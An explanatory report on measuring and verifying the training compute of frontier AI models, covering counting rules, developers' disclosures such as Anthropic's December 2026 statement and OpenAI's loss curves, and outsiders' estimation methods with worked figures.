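# Can the largest AI training runs be verified from public information, and how should forecasts about them be scored?

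## What does the compute of a training run mean, and what would it take to verify it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Researchers use it as a rough measure of a model's scale, lawmakers have written it into regulation, and forecasters try to predict it. The companies that train the largest models seldom publish the figure, so most of the available numbers are outsiders' estimates or company statements that nobody else has checked.

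Suppose a company announces that it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The announcement is true if all the operations that went into the model add up to 10^27. But people disagree about which operations to count, and hardly anyone outside the company can see them.

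Training a large language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data, split into small pieces called tokens. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behavior, mainly by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Training compute covers both stages unless otherwise specified.

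The operations run on specialised chips. One common type, Nvidia's H100, has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s in sixteen-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other, so developers get only part of that speed. Epoch AI, a research institute with a public database of AI models, puts this fraction, called utilisation, at 30 to 50 percent for large runs. At 40 percent, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and need about 290 days to reach 10^27. At 30 percent they need 386. Speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. BF16 uses sixteen and FP8 uses eight. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that halving the bits typically doubles a chip's speed. With FP8 and the same utilisation, the 290 days shrink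 to 145. An outsider who knows the cluster and the dates but not the format can misestimate the compute by a factor of two from that alone.

People in the field compare such figures by orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. 10^27 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^26 and about 26 times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Erben and colleagues calculate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with unusually full documentation. Epoch AI gives an estimate its best grade, "Confident", when it is 90 percent sure that the true value lies within a factor of three, which is about half an order of magnitude.

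Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, gives about fourfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a tolerance of a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, which makes little difference to a trend measured over a decade. But it can easily change the answer to whether a run crossed a threshold. With that tolerance, an estimate of 1.2 × 10^27 covers 4 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^27, so the true figure could be on either side of a 10^27 threshold.

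People forecast training compute partly because it has grown steadily. At five times a year, a tenfold rise takes about 17 months. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) projected in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if fourfold annual growth continued. Legal thresholds are another reason, since the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its provider. Scenarios of AI progress also depend on compute. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and 7 of the 15 quantitative ones concerned compute.

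### What counts as one run

Pretraining produces a base model, which a developer can post-train many times, releasing each result under a new name. The AI Futures Project thinks that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model, but says this is an unconfirmed guess by outsiders. If the guess is right, "the compute of GPT-5" could mean all the compute used since the start of the shared pretraining, or only the compute OpenAI added after GPT-4o.

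Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 define a large pretraining run as "the foundational training run conducted on a large amount of data", as quoted in Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025). Anything the original developer does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The same extra training can therefore create a new model when another company does it, but not when the original developer does. This rule is workable for assigning duties but doesn't help much in determining how large a run was.

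Training runs may no longer have a clear beginning and end. Erben and colleagues say developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which compute accumulates over long periods. A model's total could then gradually pass 10^27 without any single event that a forecaster could point to.

Reinforcement learning raises the question of what to count as part of the training run. The model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them, and this can take far more compute than the learning itself. The most extreme example in Erben and colleagues is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move by self-play and about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the updates to the model would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both, because the generated moves depend on the model's state at that moment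 and would be of little use for training another model.

Whether training compute includes fine-tuning used to matter little for language models. Heim and Koessler could treat fine-tuning as small compared with pretraining, and Erben and colleagues make an educated guess of about 1 percent for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B. But they estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and note that no other maker of reasoning models had shared details. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so anyone quoting a single figure from it should check which column the figure came from.

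Developers also use compute before the final run, to generate synthetic data (text written by other models), to train stronger "teacher" models whose outputs are used to train the final model (distillation), and on runs they abandon. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count nearly all of this compute, arguing that a narrow rule invites gaming. A developer could put most of its compute into a teacher and report only the small amount used to train the student, which the paper calls the distillation loophole. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, from which DeepSeek partly distilled it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and counts every computation in a model's causal history, including data preparation.

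The case for a narrower count is mostly practical. Erben and colleagues point to a well-known training dataset that drew on 17 different models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, and ask how anyone would assign a share of that compute to a model later trained on the dataset. They treat data that any developer could reuse like a human-written dataset and count no compute for it. They also exclude abandoned branches, which they consider contributions to general knowledge in the field.

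The European Commission (2025) takes an intermediate position. Its guidelines include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples that are discarded, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The guidelines exclude failed experiments and the training of a teacher model. The exclusion of teacher training seems to have been a late change, since Casper and colleagues cite the Commission's June 2025 draft as including it.

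A hypothetical model shows how much the total can differ depending on the counting rule. Its developer uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts. An older in-house model, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, generates unpublished training text using another 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An earlier pretraining run went wrong after 10^26 FLOP, and the developer discarded the result.

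| In units of 10^26 FLOP | Pretraining only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Writing the synthetic text | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the older model | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| Abandoned run | – | – | – | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

Even with every operation on record, the training compute of one model can be 4 × 10^26 or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, depending on the counting rule. This threefold gap is as wide as the margin that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates. A forecast that "a model will be trained with 10^27 FLOP" comes true only under the widest of the four rules. Combined models can produce a larger gap. If a developer joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would by default record the largest part,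 10^25, while the European Commission's wording suggests counting the sum, 10^26.

The European Commission and Epoch AI both count all operations equally whatever their precision, so an FP8 operation counts as much as a BF16 one. Erben and colleagues find this tolerable because, for the same number of operations, a higher-precision format makes a model only marginally better. However, a developer who moves from BF16 to FP8 can report up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

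### Four levels of evidence

Once the counting rule is fixed, the weakest evidence for a compute figure is a bare self-report, which nobody but the developer has checked. A self-report can still be the most accurate figure available, since only the developer holds all the records. It is never exact. Erben and colleagues note that driver settings and compilers affect the count, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. Under that allowance, the developer of the invented model could honestly report 8 × 10^26 when the true figure was slightly above 10^27.

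An outside estimate comes from people who lack access to the records and work from what the developer or the press has made public about the model, the chips or the test scores. It doesn't rely on the developer's stated total, but it often relies on the developer for the inputs to the calculation. Sometimes too few of those inputs are public. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might also exceed that threshold but lacked confirmed training details.

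A claim about training compute is corroborated when independent evidence fits it, such as power supply, chip deliveries, satellite images of a data centre or a supplier's accounts. This evidence is harder to fake than a press release, but it only shows capacity. A cluster that could have performed 10^27 operations in four months may have used half of them to serve customers or run small experiments. The evidence is more useful for setting an upper limit. If all the chips a company could access in the relevant period could perform only 5 × 10^26 operations, then it did not train a model with 10^27 operations in that time.

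In principle, public information can refute a compute figure or make it more believable, but it cannot confirm that a particular run used a particular amount. Open release of a model helps but is not enough. Anyone can count the parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in the published weights, but they still have to take the developer's word for how many tokens the model was trained on.

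Cross-checking a developer's own figures has the same weakness. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for two calculations, one from chip time and one from the size of the model and its data. Across 23 models with enough published detail, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Honest calculations can differ by a factor of two, and the researchers treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible. A dishonest developer could prepare two false figures that agree, and the researchers concede that the method would not catch fraud.

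Verifying a training run's compute means confirming it without relying on the developer's word. This requires someone outside the developer's control who has access to the hardware or its logs. Cloud companies come closest to meeting this requirement. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), they can probably determine from data they already hold how much compute a workload used and whether it was large-scale training. But the developer and the cloud company may be the same firm, and a customer can split a run between several providers.

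Proposals for stronger checks rely on compute accounting. In the scheme described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), chips would issue a receipt for every workload. A developer could then prove that it had never trained above a threshold by presenting receipts that account for the whole capacity of its data centres and include no part of such a run. An inspector could also rerun parts of a declared workload to test whether it is what the developer claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that large training programs depend on the exact hardware and its random behaviour, so even an honest developer's run may not repeat exactly, and a dishonest developer could inflate the compute that a declared workload appears to need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying which chips trained a model, and for how long, as an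 unsolved problem. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the technology for end-to-end checking in hardware was still not available.

Even a perfect log of chip activity would not settle every dispute, because it records all kinds of operations together. To separate reinforcement learning from synthetic data generation, or an abandoned run from the one that succeeded, an inspector needs to know what the code was doing, and developers guard that information more closely than their chip counts.

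## What have developers said about their own training compute?

Developers' statements about their own training compute range from full accounts that a reader can recalculate to short remarks that only rule out a number. A full account gives the model's parameter count, training tokens and chip-hours. In 2024, Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so the first two numbers give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by the chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. The three numbers are consistent, because this rate is about 35 percent of an H100's peak, a normal level of utilisation.

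DeepSeek gave the same details for DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This is again about 35 percent of the chip's peak in BF16, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, and the figure is only about 17 percent of the chip's FP8 peak. DeepSeek also wrote that its $6 million budget, which assumes $2 per chip-hour, excluded earlier research and experiments.

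### Ratios, chip counts and upper limits

Developers of closed models have usually disclosed much less. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 in early 2025 as having roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, but it had not published GPT-4's compute, so any absolute estimate based on that ratio has to start from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, that is between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 would have used ten times as much if the ratio refers to operations. It could instead refer to "effective compute", a measure that also includes gains from better algorithms. If those gains supplied a factor of two, the number of operations rose only fivefold.

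Version numbers don't reliably indicate training compute either. Earlier GPT generations each took roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer reports that Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its ratio as a picture. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 it showed a bar chart in which Grok 4's pretraining was the same size as Grok 3's, with a block of reinforcement learning about as large on top. The chart had no scale. It suggests that Grok 4 took about twice the compute of Grok 3's pretraining, and that pretraining had stopped being nearly the whole of the total, but a reader needs some other source to turn either bar into FLOP.

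A chip count is more concrete, but it gives at best the speed of training, and total compute also depends on how long the run lasted. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The run could have lasted two months or six, and it could have used all the chips throughout or only for its last stage.

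Sometimes a developer gives only a rough upper limit on a run's compute. After Anthropic contacted him about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick added a note to one of his essays (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Anthropic had told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. The quoted wording is loose, since a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP might or might not count, but the cost narrows the range. At DeepSeek's $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, and 15 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's real price and choice of chips could change that figure by a factor of two or more, but a run near 10^26 FLOP would have been hard to pay for with that money.

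### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar upper limit for many models at once. He wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, includes his explanation that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, so compute was a poorer guide to the frontier than outsiders expected.

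The same day, another co-founder, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's pretraining results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Press reports differ on which of the two men made the compute statement. A second report by IT之家 credits Jared Kaplan, while Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says Kaplan repeated what McCandlish had revealed. The fullest account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by 机器之心, a Chinese outlet that covers AI research, attributes the figure to McCandlish's post and the reasoning behind it to Kaplan's article. Kaplan reportedly went further and wrote that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without putting more than 10^26 FLOP into any single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. McCandlish is the safer source to cite for the figure, and Kaplan evidently agrees with it.

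The limit would mean little if it covered only pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a reply by McCandlish and reports that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This evidence is second-hand, and it leaves other questions open, such as whether the figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan stressed that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. If Anthropic counts only the training itself, it could use a lot of compute on synthetic data and still keep each model below 10^26.

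The word "most" is an even bigger limitation for anyone looking for the largest run. Anthropic's 2026 releases included small models such as Haiku 5.5 as well as the large Mythos and Fable models, and each counts equally towards "most". If a company releases twelve models and seven use less than 10^26 FLOP, the statement is true however much the other five used. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of frontier training runs on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He takes it to mean that some Opus models used less, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. McCandlish's statement also doesn't cover unreleased models, and Anthropic had at least three of those by November. The statement could therefore be true even if Anthropic had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.

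Nesov also suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its compute depends heavily on the counting rule. The wide rule that Casper and colleagues favour would include the compute used to train Mythos 5, which could put Opus 4.8 well above 10^26 operations, while a narrower rule would keep it below that. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which rule McCandlish used, or whether he counted operations in BF16 or FP8.

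Still, the statement changed at least one outside estimate. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8. After reading the statement, he guessed that Anthropic had used BF16, a smaller model and about half as many chips. The update was sensible, but his new estimate isn't independent evidence for Anthropic's figure, because he fitted it to that figure.

### Why the loss curves do not reveal compute

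Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Companies seldom share this number, which measures the training run more directly than any benchmark score does. Readers may be tempted to use it in place of the missing compute figures.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10 percent gives 2.30. The published figure, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average loss over a large held-out dataset. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37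 percent. For an unreleased model of November 2026 it was 0.732, or 48 percent.

Anthropic's figures are all much lower, falling from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. The lower figures don't mean that Anthropic's models predict better, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. OpenAI, for example, used its internal codebase, and code is easier to predict than most prose. Kaplan says, as Faisal reports, that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

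Comparisons of loss depend on the unit as well as the text. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, and the losses on its tokens add up to 200 for both. If the first company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.8. If the second company's splits it into 200 longer tokens, the average is 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.2 for both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, mentions a concern that this problem affects even OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4.

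Companies can get round this if they share a test. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's dataset and splits text in the same way, and it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, said that other companies would need a common dataset and might have to report loss per byte. But even a perfectly comparable loss would not reveal the compute. Researchers often describe the relation between the two with a formula of this kind:

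L = E + A / (m × C)^b

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and m is how much the developer gets out of each operation through better algorithms and data. E is the floor on the loss, set by the part of the text that no model could predict. A and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The public sees only L, and Pachocki concedes that even OpenAI doesn't know E for its dataset.

The estimate depends heavily on the missing values. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If b is 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, m × C must have grown about sixfold with a floor of 0.3 and about 70-fold with a floor of 0.6. The reader must still divide that growth between m and C. If better methods made each operation four times as productive, compute grew by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 17 in the second. OpenAI doesn't separate the two either, and attributes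 the steep fall of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning completely. Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss, on each company's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
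| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The scores are not strictly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public settings. But among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, while their scores differ by up to 22 points. The loss would look the same however much compute OpenAI put into their reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 and a lower score, as one would expect from a large pretraining run without the later training in reasoning.

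The curves are also self-reports. Kaplan argues that if companies ever agreed on a limit, a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, it could change how it winds down the last phase of pretraining without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan has a reason to stress this, since he is arguing against OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a common limit, but the mechanism is plausible. The same problem would arise with a compute limit if developers could choose how to count their compute.

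### Reasons to exaggerate, play down or keep quiet

A developer raising money for data centres gains if investors believe its models come from runs too large for rivals to match. It may also recruit more easily, since researchers want to work at developers with many chips. Both are reasons to exaggerate its training compute, or at least to announce chip counts without saying how long the chips ran.

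A low figure can also be good advertising. DIGITIMES reports that Anthropic claims leading performance with significantly less compute and capital than its competitors. McCandlish's statement fits this pitch, and he made it about two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it has no access to their training data.

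Regulation gives developers another reason to report low figures, because some laws impose duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, however, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company that only wanted to avoid the rules would be unlikely to propose this. The proposal therefore makes it less likely that Anthropic deliberately understated its compute to escape regulation, but it does not confirm the figure.

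Developers usually say nothing about their training compute, and the reason they usually give is competition. Pachocki wrote that publishing the losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and McCandlish conceded that his disclosure also had a competitive downside. Anthropic raised the same concern when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

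Developers can also disclose one quantity without disclosing another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, which is useful for judging its priorities. But a company-wide allocation doesn't show how much compute went into one model.

Securities law may have discouraged disclosure for a time. In late November, Mowshowitz suggested in thezvi that Anthropic might be unable to publish its loss curve before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale was due to end. Investors could ask why the numbers had not been in the prospectus and challenge every choice behind them. Anthropic published on 4 December, so either the obstacle was smaller than he feared or the company accepted the risk.

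The same law gives a listed company a reason to be accurate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post about Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run, complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day the run starts. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. McCandlish, by contrast, made his compute statement in a post on X.

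None of these motives is evidence that anyone has reported a false number. The critic at Tech Trenches objects that the public cannot check Anthropic's dates, but does not claim they are false. Nesov had estimated three times the compute that Anthropic's limit allows, and he concluded that his own assumptions were wrong. DeepSeek's budget misled many readers even though DeepSeek had said what it left out. A company can mislead people about compute more easily, and much more safely, with a narrow counting rule or a word like "most" than with an outright lie. But the lack of a proven falsehood is weak reassurance, since outsiders would need developers' private records to expose one.

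## How do outsiders estimate a run that its developer does not describe?

If a developer doesn't publish the total computation used in a training run, outsiders can calculate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Without either pair of figures, they can still infer a rough total from the model's test scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, explains how its staff use these methods.

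### Counting the operations

For each token, nearly every parameter in a model takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to make a prediction. Researchers call this the forward pass. To learn from the prediction, the training software then works backwards through the network. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction on to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens:

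compute ≈ 6 × N × D

If the developer goes through the dataset more than once, D includes the repeats. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two because chipmakers usually state speeds that way. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

The documentation includes a case where the shortcut formula can be checked against a full count. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most large language models), describes a model with 213 million parameters. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 3.1 × 10^8 per token for the forward pass. Training covered 7.5 billion tokens, so the total was about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18, 37 percent too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from two tables that turn words into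 lists of numbers. They hold 62 million parameters, but the model only looks values up in them and does no arithmetic. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables are such a small share of the total that the error is negligible.

Long texts cause the opposite error, making 6 × N × D too low. A transformer compares each token with others in the text, which takes operations that don't correspond to any parameter. In the 2017 model, these comparisons make up about 3 percent of the work in an attention layer when the text is 20 tokens long and, by the same calculation, about three quarters at 2,000 tokens. The share is much smaller in models with wider layers, but training on very long documents still takes more arithmetic than the estimate includes.

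For mixture-of-experts models, N has to be the number of active parameters, because these models consist partly of separate blocks, the "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Using the total would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too much, and would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek used more compute than Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B.

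An estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning has to count the tokens the model generates as well as those it trains on. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2N operations, while training on one takes 6N. If a developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total is 26N per trained token, and a count based on 6N misses more than three quarters of it. Outsiders seldom know how many tokens a developer generated. Epoch AI records a total of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, so post-training would be about 6 percent of the total. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20 percent. These shares differ by a factor of three, but the difference changes R1's total by less than a fifth. It would change the total much more for a model that used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

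### Chips and time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one day of use of one Nvidia V100 chip). Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have used a sixteen-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and that utilisation was 30 percent. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, whereas 50 percent utilisation would give 1.35 × 10^22. Because the estimate depends so much on assumed utilisation, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

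Developers rarely report utilisation. Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database, gives a value for only 63 of 3,731 models. There are also two ways to measure it. One counts only the operations that contribute to the trained model, and the other counts everything the chips do, including results they recalculate to save memory. An outsider who uses the wider measure overestimates the training compute.

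Outsiders can estimate a run's chip-hours by dividing its known cost by the hourly price of a chip. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, from its reported cost and the rates of a French cloud provider. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it converted Anthropic's figure of a "few tens of millions of dollars" into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The single figure in the table, 3.4 × 10^25, is almost exactly the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, so quoting it alone leaves out a nearly tenfold uncertainty.

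### Both methods on one model

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for an outsider to use both methods. Counting gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP already mentioned. For the hardware method, the 30.84 million chip-hours equal 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, and an H100's peak in BF16 is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilisation, this gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 percent more than the count. The usual utilisation range of 30 to 50 percent gives 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the count.

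The hardware estimate can also come out lower than the estimate from parameters and tokens. For the older Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI multiplied 1.72 million A100 chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and 40 percent utilisation, and got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its calculation from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gave 8.4 × 10^23. The database records 8.1 × 10^23 and a utilisation of 41.9 percent, exactly the value needed to get 8.1 × 10^23 from the chip-hours. Epoch AI apparently derived the utilisation from the compute estimate, so the utilisation figure is not independent evidence for that estimate.

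The first figure Meta gave for Llama 2, 3.3 million chip-hours, covers the pretraining of all the Llama 2 models, and only about half of it went into the 70B version. An outsider who used the full figure for the 70B model would estimate nearly twice its actual training compute, a larger error than any reasonable guess about utilisation would cause.

### What happens as the inputs go missing

Few developers of large closed models publish all of these numbers. To see how much each one matters, suppose Meta had kept more and more of them secret. The example uses a cluster of 16,000 chips, which would take about 80 days to deliver the 30.84 million chip-hours.

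| What the outsider knows | What the outsider has to guess | Lowest to highest result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Nothing | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, chip type, number format | Utilisation: 30 to 50 percent | 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, chip type | Also the format: BF16 or FP8 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Number of chips, chip type | Also the length: 30 to 180 days | 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 |
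| Chip type | Also the number of chips: 5,000 to 50,000 | 3.8 × 10^24 to 7.7 × 10^26 |

People discuss utilisation the most, but it affects the estimate less than any other input, and far less than the length of the run or the number of chips. For GPT-6 Astra, outsiders are roughly in the fourth row of the table. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president on the number of chips, but calculating the total compute also requires the length of the run.

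The ranges in the table are too wide to serve as 90% intervals, because they assume that all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. Suppose that each guess is right to within a factor f with 90 percent probability. The combined factor F is then roughly:

ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]

In the last row, the factors either side of the middle are about 1.3 for utilisation, 1.4 for the format, 2.4 for the length and 3.2 for the number of chips. Multiplying them gives 14, but the formula, which assumes the errors are independent, gives 4.6. With a factor of 4.6, the interval would run from about 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, the errors are often not independent. For example, if every input comes from the same made-up leak, they are all wrong.

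Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, which it has defined as 90% intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, describes at greater length what each grade requires.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical basis | What an estimate of 10^26 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | A technical paper gives the chips and the training time | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
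| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | A detailed leak, an engineer on a podcast, the size of a data centre | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar abilities | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

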